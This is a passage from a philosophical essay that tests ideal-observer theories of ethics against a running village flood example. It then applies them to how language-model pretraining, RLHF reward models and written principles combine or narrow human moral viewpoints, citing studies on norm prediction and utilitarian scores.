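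*Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth's theory can explain how people genuinely disagree. If the farmer and the mill owner are both making claims about how any ideal observer would react, they contradict each other rather than just report their own feelings. But this argument concerns ordinary people, while Brandt's worry was about disagreement between ideal observers.

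A defender of ideal observers could also give up the hope of a verdict on every case. Ben-Moshe cites Thomas Carson, who argued that if ideal observers agree about some moral questions and not others, then some questions have objectively correct answers and others don't. This seems the best reply to Brandt. Another reply is what *An Alternative to Relativism* calls divergentism, the view that two people in ideal conditions can disagree although neither lacks information or reasons badly, and that the truth still isn't relative to either of them. Someone who believes in independent moral facts can accept this, but Firth could not, because one of two equally ideal judges would then be wrong, and something other than an ideal judge's reaction would have to make him wrong.

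### Knowing everything at once

Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact and pictures all of them vividly at once. Brandt objected that a being who knew everything could never be surprised, disappointed or anxious. Its emotional life would be so unlike ours that it could hardly count as normal in other respects.

David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) and Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) later gave further reasons to doubt that full information is a coherent condition. Both criticize the theory that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. Their arguments also apply to a judge who must understand other people's lives, because he too has to know what each life is like for the person living it.

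Some of an ideal observer's knowledge interferes with the rest. Suppose an old shepherd is content partly because he has never wondered about life outside his valley. An observer who can vividly picture life in a great city cannot at the same moment experience the shepherd's life as he does.

If the judge experienced the lives one at a time, memories of the earlier lives would affect how the judge experienced the later ones. Sobel considers wiping the judge's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. The judge would then have to compare many remembered lives at once, and it is unclear why anyone should trust the preferences of someone who had been through this. Rosati stresses that people's characters affect what they can appreciate. A cautious person and a reckless one find different things vivid, and nobody can be both at once. If becoming fully informed would turn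 someone into a very different person, she may reasonably ask why that person's wishes should count as advice for her.

Jaśtal finds a similar conflict in the observer's sympathy. To know how the flood felt to the people involved, the observer has to share all their feelings equally. He may lose any steady reaction of his own if he does this too well, but may miss something that matters if he holds back.

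Kawall defends omniscient observers against the related complaint that humans could never know how one would react. He argues that we can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation, and that a well-informed person of good character can often predict an ideal observer's reaction without being omniscient. He sees no reason to take seriously the possibility that the observer's view of a white lie depends on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. This answers the complaint about access well, but it doesn't help much against Sobel and Rosati, because it assumes that an ideal observer could exist.

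A more promising reply, suggested by Brandt, is that the observer needs only the facts that could change his reaction. Firth objected that this requires a second, omniscient observer to know which facts the first one needs. Firth was right if the definition must guarantee in advance that nothing has been left out. In practice, people find out which facts are relevant one at a time. If somebody mentions the gate and the verdict changes, the gate was relevant. People never learn that their list is complete, but they can still tell that one judge is better informed than another.

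Sobel himself allows this limited kind of idealizing. In a later paper that Ben-Moshe cites, he says the most obvious reason for it is to give a person a more accurate understanding of what her options would be like. Such understanding comes in degrees, and a person can improve hers without holding every possible life in mind.

### One spectator for many people

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls criticized a kind of ideal judge, a spectator who sympathizes perfectly with everyone, feels each gain and loss as if it were his own, and approves of whatever produces the greatest total satisfaction. In Rawls's words, quoted by Ben-Moshe, this spectator organizes "the desires of all persons into one coherent system of desire".

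Suppose that keeping the sluice gate shut all summer would be worth 4 to each of ten villagers, but would flood the hired man's cottage and cost him 30. The total is

10 × 4 − 30 = 10,

so the sympathetic spectator approves. A single person might sensibly accept the same bargain and put up with one very bad day for the sake of ten slightly better ones, because he would be there to enjoy the better days. The hired man gets the loss and other people get the gains. Rawls's complaint was that utilitarianism applies to a whole society a way of choosing that makes sense within one life, and so does not take seriously the fact that people are distinct.

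The spectator approves of this outcome because he adds up everyone's gains and losses and looks only at the total. The total would be the same if all eleven people gained 10/11, so he has no reason to prefer that outcome. His impartiality doesn't prevent this, since he would approve just as readily if the cottage belonged to the mill owner. Extra knowledge wouldn't change his judgment either, because he already knows how much the hired man suffers.

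For the same reason, the objection applies to summing people's actual preferences without idealizing anybody. If the eleven villagers honestly report how much they care about the gate and their answers are added up, the hired man loses. He also loses a vote, by ten to one. Harsanyi's chooser, who has an equal chance of being any of the eleven, expects to gain about 0.9 by keeping the gate shut, and so keeps it shut. Harsanyi's method gave a more attractive answer about repairing the sluice for the farmer only because the larger total happened to favour the person with the most to lose.

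The best reply to Rawls's objection is that an ideal judge doesn't have to add up people's gains and losses. Sayre-McCord, in *Sentiments and Spectators*, notes that Rawls himself recognized that whether an impartial spectator turns out to be a utilitarian depends on the traits we give him. Sayre-McCord thinks Firth's observer comes close to a utilitarian one, because it knows all the facts and has equal concern for everyone affected. That seems to read too much into Firth's list of traits. Being disinterested stops the observer from favouring the farmer as such, but doesn't require it to add his losses to other people's gains. Michael Campbell's benevolent observer is more vulnerable to the objection.

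Smith's spectator considers people one by one. Smith wrote that we don't mourn a man's death because he was part of society, any more than we regret losing a guinea because it was part of a thousand. Our concern for the multitude is made up of our concern for the individuals in it. At the cottage, such a spectator would imagine himself in the hired man's place and ask whether he would resent the villagers. He would also ask whether he could go along with their motive. Saving 4 is a poor motive for flooding someone's home, even when ten people share it.

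Smith allows some such sacrifices. He says the spectator sees a patriot who dies for his country as "but one of the multitude", bound to give himself up for the greater number. But Smith gives no formula for deciding when the interests of the many outweigh those of one person.

### Whose impartiality?

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young attacked the ideal of impartiality in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990). She argued that no real person can reason from no particular standpoint, and that trying to do so requires people to set aside feelings and circumstances they need to judge well. She also argued that the ideal has a political effect, because when a dominant group takes its own experience for the neutral point of view, other groups' experience looks like special pleading.

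Suppose a committee of landowners assesses the flood damage. None of them lost anything, and they sincerely try to be fair. They list the crops, the fences and the soil, because these are what a flood damages on a farm as they know it. When the hired man asks about his harvest wages, they tell him that the committee has to consider the whole village, not one man's interests. His position lets him know something about the flood that they don't, but they treat that position as a reason to discount what he says.

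Other feminist philosophers made related criticisms, several of which Kawall discusses. Donna Haraway called the view from nowhere a "god-trick". Margaret Urban Walker complained that moral philosophers seldom picture the person judging as a close friend, a perceptive adviser or an anthropologist in the field, though such people are often best placed to learn what a situation is like for those in it. Marilyn Friedman doubted that people can detect their own biases by thinking alone. She recommended dialogue because other people may easily notice a prejudice that its owner can't see.

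Kawall accepts the advice but denies that it counts against ideal observers. Firth was explaining what makes a moral judgment correct, not telling people to imagine themselves omniscient when they deliberate. If talking to the hired man is the best way to find out what an ideal observer would think, the committee should talk to him. Young's criticism also relies, in a sense, on the ideal. The committee's report is objectionable because it passes off a partial view as an impartial one, and it would be strange to mind this if impartiality had no value.

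These replies save the ideal observer as a standard, but Young was also concerned with what people do in its name. The observer is hypothetical, so it can't contradict the committee that claims to speak for it. Young wanted institutions that let excluded groups speak for themselves, and the hired man could contradict the committee if he had a seat on it.

Ben-Moshe's account of how a spectator outgrows his society's prejudices gives some support to both sides. John Newton came to see enslaved Africans as fellow human beings by living among them, which is the kind of knowledge Walker and Friedman recommend. But in the passages Ben-Moshe quotes, only Newton speaks. He defends the women of Sherbro by reporting that their modesty "would not disgrace an English woman", so he was still judging them by English standards even after his sympathy had widened a great deal.

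### A spectator who is only human

Many of the objections so far apply because the observer is superhuman. Ben-Moshe's modest spectator has no such powers, though his reactions still determine what is right. Perhaps nobody in a given society has reached his position yet, but people can work towards it from experiences they already have.

Ben-Moshe illustrates this with a boy whose mother praises him for a drawing that his brother made. He may enjoy the praise at first, but later it stops satisfying him because she has the facts wrong. Later still, he realizes that she may praise even his own drawings because she is his mother, and he wants to hear from someone with no reason to be kind. He has found out for himself that a good judge needs to be informed and disinterested.

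The example also bears on a difficulty raised by the philosopher David Enoch. We read a watch in good light because good light helps us find out the time, which doesn't depend on our reading. Someone who thinks that an observer's reaction *makes* an act right can't justify ideal conditions this way, because there is no independent fact for the observer to find, and so the conditions look arbitrary. Ben-Moshe replies that we start by judging conduct by other people's approval and already discount approval that comes from ignorance or favouritism, so imagining a better spectator extends that practice. He doesn't claim that this refutes realists like Enoch, who think our moral practice presupposes facts that don't depend on anybody's reactions.

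Ben-Moshe's position on disagreement is a version of Carson's. The universal spectator limits what a society may approve of, so slavery and genocide are wrong everywhere, but Russian and French ideals of politeness can both be acceptable within those limits. Ben-Moshe concedes that a complicated political decision may require more knowledge than any human can acquire.

On Sayre-McCord's reading, Smith's spectator is even more ordinary. He has to understand the people principally concerned, but he doesn't have to know an act's remote effects or care equally about everyone it might affect. He even shares what Smith called our "irregularities" of sentiment. He blames a murderer more than someone who tried to kill and failed. He sympathizes more with someone who has lost a lover than with someone who has lost a leg, even though losing a leg is the worse calamity, because heartbreak is easier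 to imagine than bodily pain. If two mill owners left their gates shut and only one of them flooded a neighbour's field, he would judge that owner more harshly.

Smith defended several of these quirks as useful, though we might want to idealize them away. Judging people by results gives them a reason to succeed as well as to mean well, and it removes a temptation to pry into their intentions. Sayre-McCord thinks this defense does not make usefulness Smith's real standard. Smith's spectator also cares about usefulness, provided nobody's happiness comes from something improper, and Smith was relying on the spectator's standard even as he defended it.

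A standard can fail when judged by itself, even though such a test may sound circular. Smith pointed out that if we saw a man cheering at an unjust execution ordered by a tyrant, we would condemn his approval as well as the execution. People can judge their own habits of approval in the same way, and if a standard cannot be defended by its own criteria, they have a reason to change it. Passing the test proves less because, as Sayre-McCord puts it, "Reflexive endorsement is no evidence of truth".

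Ben-Moshe thinks this test risks being empty. A spectator who examines his own reactions will find that he shares them, and so will approve. A different spectator might not approve, but then it is unclear why that spectator wasn't the standard in the first place. Ben-Moshe would have actual people check whether they can recognize their own best selves in the spectator. This helps explain why the spectator's opinion should matter to them. But it is a weaker check on prejudice, because a slaveholder will probably recognize his best self more easily in a spectator who is fair only among slaveholders. Ben-Moshe answers that most slaveholders could have reached the universal spectator through imagination and the wish to deserve approval, even if they chose not to.

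The modest spectator withstands the objections from Brandt, Sobel and Rosati, and Rawls fairly well, because Smith claims less for him than Firth does for his observer. Young's objection is harder to answer. Smith allows rank and custom to influence the spectator within limits, and defends their influence because it supports social order. A spectator who shares the village's respect for mill owners could know every fact about the flood and have nothing to gain, yet still listen a little less to the hired man, who has no rank.

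### What a mixture of verdicts keeps

Suppose the villagers have all learned about the gate and put aside their debts and family ties, yet three of them say 90 and seven say 120. At least one group is still mistaken if Firth was right, but there may be no mistake if Brandt was. A mixture that puts 30 per cent on 90 and 70 per cent on 120 preserves the disagreement in either case. It can also keep the hired man's complaint as a complaint, provided that somebody recorded it, which is an advantage over a single ideal verdict. The sympathetic spectator would have turned the complaint into a negative number and added it to other people's gains.

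But the mixture gives no reason to prefer 120 to 90. The percentages would be the same whether the seven had thought harder than the three or had merely copied one another. Condorcet's theorem can't settle the matter because it assumes a standard for being right, and the villagers may disagree about what that standard is.

Smith's spectator provides only a limited kind of reason. He can ask whether the person who gave a verdict knew about the gate, had anything to gain and had listened to the hired man. Those questions would rule out the original 20, but they might rule out neither 90 nor 120. The village could then settle on a figure by voting or appointing an arbitrator, and the mill owner would have to pay it, but this would not show that the villagers on the losing side were wrong.

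## What training does to the mix of viewpoints

Whether and how a trained model combines its sources' judgments is an empirical question, and the answer changes during training. Learning to predict text leaves the viewpoints largely separate, and the model switches between them depending on the preceding text. Post-training then narrows the range of viewpoints, mostly through the influence of people who did not write the original text.

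### Mean, mixture and mode

Suppose a travelling family asks to camp on the village common, and every villager rates the idea from 1 (never) to 7 (always welcome). Half of them write 1 and half write 7. The mean is 4, a view that nobody holds. Sampling from the mixture of views gives 1 half the time and 7 half the time. The mode is the most common rating, so if 51 villagers in a hundred write 1, the mode is 1. A model that has learned these proportions will answer 1 almost every time at a temperature near zero, which wrongly suggests that the whole village opposes the family.

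Basic training pushes a model towards the mixture because of how developers score its predictions. The penalty for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives 1 and 7 a probability of one half each has a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69, for every villager. A model that puts 98 per cent on the mean and 1 per cent on each extreme has a penalty of ln 100, or about 4.6, because nobody writes 4. The mean would do better if the model had to name a single number and the penalty were the squared distance from each villager's rating. The average penalty would then be 9 for 4 and 18 for either extreme.

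So asking a model for "the view" of its sources is ambiguous. "What would a villager say?" has two common answers, 1 and 7. "What is the village's average rating?" has one answer, 4. "Should the family be allowed to camp here?" may depend on whether the family has ever stolen anything, which can't be learned from the ratings. A model can answer one of these questions well and another badly.

### Guessing who is writing

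A base model almost always has some context to go on, and the context contains clues about the writer. Suppose that 30 in every 100 letters from the family's opponents begin "Since the thefts last autumn", and only 2 in every 100 letters from its supporters do. Given that opening, the probability that the writer is an opponent is

(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.94,

so a model that predicts well will continue the letter with a rating of 1 about 94 per cent of the time. In general, the probability it gives to an answer y in a context c is

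p(y|c) = P(1|c)f₁(y|c) + P(2|c)f₂(y|c) + … + P(k|c)fₖ(y|c),

where P(i|c) is the probability that writer i is the one writing. In the idealized case that Zhang and colleagues analysed, every expert had the same weight in every situation. Here the weights move with each sentence.

This weakens the argument that opposite biases cancel. A model trained on all the letters from the evenly divided village has no overall lean, but it may still continue nearly every individual letter in a one-sided way. Opponents and supporters who use it to draft letters each get arguments for their own side. The biases cancel only if they have equal weight within a given conversation, and balance across the corpus doesn't guarantee that.

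Explanations of how one network imitates so many people are still largely conjecture. The network might identify the kind of writer and then run a separate routine for that kind. It might place writers along dimensions such as education, mood and politics, and associate each position with particular knowledge and attitudes. Or it might have a single body of general knowledge and use it to infer what a particular writer knows, believes and wants to say. Real networks may combine these methods or use none of them.

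The difference would matter in the flood example, where no single writer knows about both the gate and the value of the crop. If the network is like a filing cabinet, it has no drawer for a writer who knows both, so post-training could only select or blend the writers already in it. A network with general knowledge and a separate picture of the writer is more promising, because a developer could perhaps set the "writer" to somebody who knows everything in the corpus. The model that Abreu and colleagues trained on single facts combined facts from different sources about a third of the time, which doesn't fit either sketch neatly.

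In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares argue that predicting many people is different from being like any of them. They imagine an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar. She doesn't become drunk by doing this, and being drunk would make her worse at it, because she might mix up a drunk Alice with a drunk Carol. They add that training teaches a model to predict particular writers in context rather than to imitate an average.

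If they are right, a model could reproduce all the villagers' prejudices without sharing any of them. That removes one worry about learning from biased people, but it doesn't make the model impartial, just as we can't learn what an actress thinks when sober from how well she plays drunks. Yudkowsky and Soares expect whatever lies behind the roles to be quite unlike a human being, and they say that a model trained only on people's kindest writing would be giving a performance. A performance may be enough for a single verdict, because an actress who accurately plays a well-informed judge will name the same figure as the judge. It would become unreliable in a case so unlike the ones she studied that the role no longer determines what she should say.

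The analogy is also limited, because the actress had a mind of her own before she walked into the bar, while a network starts from random settings and acquires all its abilities through training. Her example shows that a predictor need not resemble the people it predicts, but it doesn't establish how closely a particular network resembles them.

### Predicting what a group thinks

Models are very good at estimating the average human view. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They used ratings from 555 people in the United States, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario had about 40 ratings. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5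 to estimate the average American rating of each scenario five times and averaged its answers.

GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the average ratings. On a typical scenario they were 0.68 points from the average, closer than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. When the researchers rounded the estimates to whole numbers to match the participants' ratings, GPT-4.5 was still closer to the average than 553 of them. Three newer models, tested in August 2025 with the same rounding, did better than 96 to 98.7 per cent of participants.

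The comparison favors the models, because the participants were giving their own ratings rather than trying to predict anything. A villager who writes 1 about the common is 3 points from the mean even though he has reported his opinion perfectly, and a machine that printed 4 every time would be closer to the mean than anyone in the village. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ, but defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate manners are mostly reporting what they think the shared norm is. That is plausible for belching in a lift, but much less so for a dispute in which people know they disagree.

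In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to estimate what percentage of women, of men or of non-binary people would call each of 120 online comments toxic. They scored the estimates against separate ratings by members of each group. A single estimate from a GPT model had a smaller squared error than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. For women's judgments, one model estimate was about as accurate as the mean of three to five women's own ratings.

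Beating one person's rating is easier than it sounds, though. If exactly half of a group would call a comment toxic, using one member's answer to estimate that share gives either 0 or 100 per cent. Both are wrong by 50 points, so any figure strictly between them is better. If 90 per cent would call it toxic, one member's answer has a mean squared error of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so a model does better if its estimate is within 30 points of the true share.

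People still did better than the models on a harder test, which was to predict which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Estimates by people from those groups correlated at 0.31 with the true differences. Three of the models, all using extended reasoning, scored below 0.08, and only GPT-5.1 with moderate or little reasoning came close to the human figure. A model can therefore estimate well how toxic most people find a comment and still miss how a small group's judgments differ.

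Even very accurate estimates of this kind show only that a model is good at averaging. The researchers score a model by how closely it matches what people actually said, so any error those people share counts as correct. In ancient Athens, for example, a model would get a perfect score for reporting that onlookers find nothing wrong with abandoning a newborn.

The models also tend to make similar mistakes. Strimling and colleagues compared the four models' errors across the 555 scenarios and found a positive correlation between every pair, from 0.29 to 0.60. All four rated mumbling at the movies below 2, whereas people rated it 4, presumably because mumbling sounds bad in general but is a considerate way to talk in a cinema. All four also overrated kissing there, which the researchers suspect comes from novels and films. If so, the models learned how people write about kissing in a cinema,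 which differs somewhat from how people judge it in real life.

Amin and colleagues also found that letting a model reason before it answered often made its estimates worse. In the reasoning they inspected, models tended to switch from estimating what the group would say to applying a definition of toxicity. For example, given a comment that called all men trash, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B reasoned that the comment did not target non-binary people and estimated that 42 per cent of them would call it toxic, but the true figure was 89 per cent.

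This drift isn't always a fault, since an ideal judge also judges the case itself rather than relying on a poll. But a model that stops averaging may end up further from an ideal judge than the average was. Here, the drift led the model to a narrower standard than the raters had. The raters responded to the comment's hostility, whoever it was aimed at, while the model's judgment depended on whether they were the comment's grammatical target.

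### How post-training narrows the range

The toxicity estimates also show roughly how post-training changes the spread of answers. Amin and colleagues had base and post-trained versions of the same models estimate women's judgments. The table converts their figures into percentage points. "Lean" is how far the estimates were off on average, and "scatter" is the standard deviation of repeated answers.

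| Model | Lean, base | Lean, post-trained | Scatter, base | Scatter, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 0.9 | 9.8 | about 18 | about 3 |
| Ministral 3 14B (Mistral) | 1.7 | 9.2 | about 9 | about 2 |

The base models' answers varied widely but centered roughly on the right answer, while the post-trained models' answers clustered closely around a wrong one. Someone who asks only once is still better off with the post-trained model, because a single answer from the base model can be far off. Averaging many answers removes the variation but not the post-trained model's bias. Users could easily mistake that model's consistency for considered judgment.

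Developers often train assistants to be cautious about offensive language, which may explain the lean, but Amin and colleagues call the comparison soft evidence and don't claim to have isolated the cause. Base models are also hard to test on a task that requires following instructions. The largest Gemma base model gave usable answers for only 19 of the 120 comments.

Different companies' post-training can move the same kind of judgment in opposite directions. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked base and chat versions of eleven models for the probability that a plan would succeed and, separately, for the probability that it would fail. Consistent answers add up to 100, and the score is their sum minus 100. Post-training lowered the score in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family, by 15.2 to 40.9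 points.

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimism, but the label is doubtful. A model scores +10 whether it rates success at 70 and failure at 40 or the reverse. The score seems to measure a model's tendency to rate whatever event the question mentions as likely. Even so, the base and chat versions of each model share an architecture and basic training, so the human text used in that training can't explain why they differ. The test concerns forecasts, and moral verdicts might not change in the same way.

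### Ranking answers by pooled comparisons

A common method of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second network, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the probability of a rater choosing A over B is as close as possible to

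1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Each answer gets only one score, even when raters disagree about it.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model's scores would rank answers by their Borda count, a voting rule, if the model were trained on unlimited comparisons and could give any answer any score. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another candidate answer.

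Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short version of the proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted average chance of winning must equal its observed average win rate, since otherwise a small change in its score would improve the fit. The predicted chance rises with the answer's score, so an answer that wins more often on average must have a higher score.

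This method can leave out how much people care. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A by 1 point, on some common scale of how much it matters to them, and 40 per cent prefer B by 5 points. On average, raters are better off with B by

0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points.

If 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and each rater always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. The reward model then scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and the language model learns to give A.

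This outcome depends on raters always picking the option they prefer. Suppose instead that each rater's choices follow the formula above, with the rater's strength of preference replacing the difference in scores. Someone who prefers A by 1 point then picks it only 73 per cent of the time, while someone who prefers B by 5 points picks A less than 1 per cent of the time. A wins 0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.007, or about 44 per cent of comparisons, so B comes out ahead. The percentages now partly reflect strength of preference, because raters with weak preferences choose less consistently. This doesn't solve the problem in general because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, very different patterns of strong and weak preference can produce the same percentages.

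Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students about college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather read about things other than Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who depended on the information lose a great deal. The reward model has no information about who the raters are, so it cannot distinguish between preferences that come from having money and judgments about what makes an answer helpful.

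The Borda count is a majority vote when there are only two answers, but with three or more it can favour an answer that few people would have given. Suppose 45 per cent of the villagers want the family never to camp on the common, 45 per cent want them always to be welcome, and 10 per cent favour two weeks a year. Everyone at the extremes ranks the two weeks second, and those who favour the two weeks are evenly divided between the extremes. Compared with either extreme, the two-week answer is preferred by 55 per cent of the villagers. Each extreme is preferred by 45 per cent over the two weeks and by 50 per cent over the other extreme, an average of 47.5 per cent, so the two-week answer wins.

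A model trained on a village's letters can answer something like 4 even when nearly all the letters say 1 or 7. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers, and mention the old complaint that this rewards blandness. The model sounds more like an impartial judge than the letters do, but nobody has checked whether the family stole anything, and a judge who had checked might well choose 1 or 7.

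How far the model's answers move depends on how hard the developers push. In the idealized case, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability before this training) × e^(βr),

where r is its score and a larger β means a harder push. The two-week answer's score is higher than the others' by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the model gave it 10 per cent of the time to begin with, it ends up giving it 12 per cent of the time when β is 1, 45 per cent when β is 10, and 86 per cent when β is 20. A modest difference in popularity can become near-uniformity.

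Training can make a rare answer the most common one, but it can't raise the probability of an answer that started at zero. Suppose the model's answer about the flood is 120 once in ten thousand times, and β times the gap between that answer's score and the others' is 12. After training, the answer is 120 about 94 per cent of the time. People are often better at recognizing a good answer than at composing one, so raters could in principle pick out a verdict that none of them would have written.

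Whether they would do so here depends on what the answer contains. Raters who believe that the flood was unavoidable will mark down an answer that gives only the figure 120. An answer that also mentions the open question of the sluice gate and quotes the apprentice's letter gives them more information, and some may change their minds before they choose. To that extent, the comparison collects better-informed verdicts, as idealizing requires. But raters in a hurry may choose the answer that agrees with what they already think.

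Which answer wins also depends on the list of candidates. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, so A wins. If we add a paraphrase of B that everybody finds slightly clumsier than the original, A still beats each version 60 per cent of the time. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and its own paraphrase every time, so its average win rate is 70 per cent and it overtakes A, even though no rater has changed their mind.

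Language models produce paraphrases like this constantly. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers can often merge exact copies, and one proposed remedy gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. Someone then has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close. People's opinions of the travellers partly determine whether they treat "they may stay for a fortnight" and "they should leave after a fortnight" as the same answer.

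Halpern and colleagues also report that developers often record only the majority's choice for each pair of answers before they fit the scores. A 51 to 49 split is then recorded the same way as a 99 to 1 split. This also changes the voting rule, since answers now rank by how many of these pairwise votes they win.

Even the full percentages can hide the kind of disagreement behind them. A village may split 50 to 50 over who camps on the common because nobody cares, or because people on both sides feel strongly. Under some conditions, asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can help distinguish these cases, because a villager who feels strongly will take the same side both times, while an indifferent one will often switch.

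Some methods try to keep the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. For the camping question, it could show that opinion varies widely, where an ordinary reward model gives one middling score. They tested the method on real comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others whether an answer avoided harm. It detected the conflict without being given any information about it.

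Another approach replaces single scores with a set of probabilities for picking among the answers, chosen so that no other set would beat it in a vote, on average. If majorities of equal size prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it gives each answer a third of the time. Both methods preserve more of the original mixture without correcting it.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

Raters' choices can introduce their own views. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) tested seven openly available reward models, mostly from 2023. She had each model score every possible answer to 493 questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. She then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 groups, defined by traits such as age, income, religion and region.

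How closely a reward model matched people's views overall depended mainly on the model. But the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Taken together, the models came closest to the views of people from the American South with less formal education. Describing a target group in the prompt did not reliably shift the scores towards that group's views.

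Part of the agreement may come from the method. If a reward model gives every answer to a question about the same score, the scores convert to nearly equal percentages, which resemble the responses of a divided group more than those of a united one. Several reward models that only weakly prefer some answers over others would therefore all seem to favour the most divided groups. The results are better evidence that reward models resemble one another than that they favour Southerners.

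Yang also tested these reward models for stereotypes and found biases that differed between models. Combining several reward models might therefore dilute some stereotypes, but it would do little to reduce the preference that most of them have for the same groups.

### Written principles

Developers can also write down how they want a model to judge, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. In principle this is the most direct way to idealize human viewpoints, because they can describe an informed and disinterested judge. Halpern and colleagues caution that a constitution itself combines people's views about principles, and that somebody still has to use discretion when its principles conflict.

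Much depends on the exact instruction. A developer who wants neutrality might tell the model not to take sides about the common. The model then gives no rating. Its words favour neither camp, but if the village already keeps the family out, they will still sleep on the road that night. A developer who wants balance might have the model present the cases for ratings of 1 and 7. A single answer then includes the village's mix of views, and it can repeat the story about the thefts as one side's argument without anyone checking whether it is true.

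Given an instruction to reflect, the model would have to consider what the villagers would think if they looked into the thefts and imagined arriving at the common with nowhere else to go. This is the only one of the three instructions that involves idealizing the villagers' views, and it is the hardest to check. A developer can count how many paragraphs each side received, but to grade the model's reflection she needs some idea of what a good judge would conclude, which comes from her own judgment, from raters or from another model.

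The people who write the principles are also partial judges. There are far fewer of them than there are writers in a corpus, and their document is meant to apply to every conversation, so any mistake in it affects every conversation. If they overlook the hired man's wages, as the committee of landowners did, adding more conversations won't reveal the omission. But outsiders can read a published principle and object to it. The hired man could point to the sentence that leaves him out, which he could hardly do with a slant spread over billions of documents.

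Every post-training method adds judges. Post-training idealizes human viewpoints only if those judges know more than the original writers or have less to gain. A developer could meet that condition by giving raters more information, such as the apprentice's letter, and excluding people with a stake in the answer, such as anyone who owes money at the mill.

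## What scale and diversity do to a model's moral judgments

Larger models have usually learned from more text than smaller ones, and so from more people. If pooling views leads towards impartiality, a model's moral judgments should become more impartial as it grows and its sources become more varied. Most researchers have instead measured how far a model's answers are from the average human answer.

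That distance is hard to interpret. The five villagers' average for the flood is 60, and the informed judge's figure is 120. Estimates of 20 and 100 are both 40 away from the average, but only 100 is closer than the average to the judge's figure. A model that estimates 60 has the same error as the villagers, though in a dispute where people's errors cancel, matching the average would be right. So we can count a move away from the human average as progress only if we have a separate reason to think that people are wrong and that the model is moving in the right direction.

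### Kidneys, torture and the greater good

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale is a questionnaire with nine statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five of them measure impartial beneficence, the view that we should do the most good for everyone even if it requires great personal sacrifice. One is that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone with kidney failure. The other four measure instrumental harm, a willingness to hurt some people for the greater good, for example by torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb. A consistent utilitarian would score high on both.

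Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave these statements to 15 assistants from 2023 and 2024 in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*. They worded the instructions in six ways, some with the scale reversed, and collected ten answers to each statement under each wording, for a total of 540 answers per model. The models reasoned about each statement before rating it. Each model received two scores, and the researchers discarded five of the 30 because the model's answers varied too much to indicate a view.

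In published results used for comparison, 282 people, most of them college-educated, averaged 3.65 on beneficence and 3.31 on harm. A much larger Latin American sample had similar averages, 3.88 and 3.38.

Eleven of the 14 models with usable scores on beneficence endorsed it more than people did. Google's small Gemma 7B scored highest, at 6.14. Ten of the 11 models with usable scores on harm rejected it more strongly than people did. Marraffini and colleagues call this combination an "artificial morality" because it matches neither the public's views nor any of the moral theories they considered.

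In five families of models, we can compare a smaller model with a larger one. (OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish sizes, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were the more capable models in their pairs.)

| Smaller and larger model | Beneficence, smaller | Beneficence, larger | Harm, smaller | Harm, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 5.49 | 4.01 | discarded | 2.02 |
| Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B | 5.58 | 4.21 | 3.22 | 2.11 |
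| Yi 6B and 34B | 5.37 | 4.63 | 3.72 | discarded |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4.78 | 3.64 | 3.03 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Opus | 4.43 | 3.13 | 2.12 | 2.97 |

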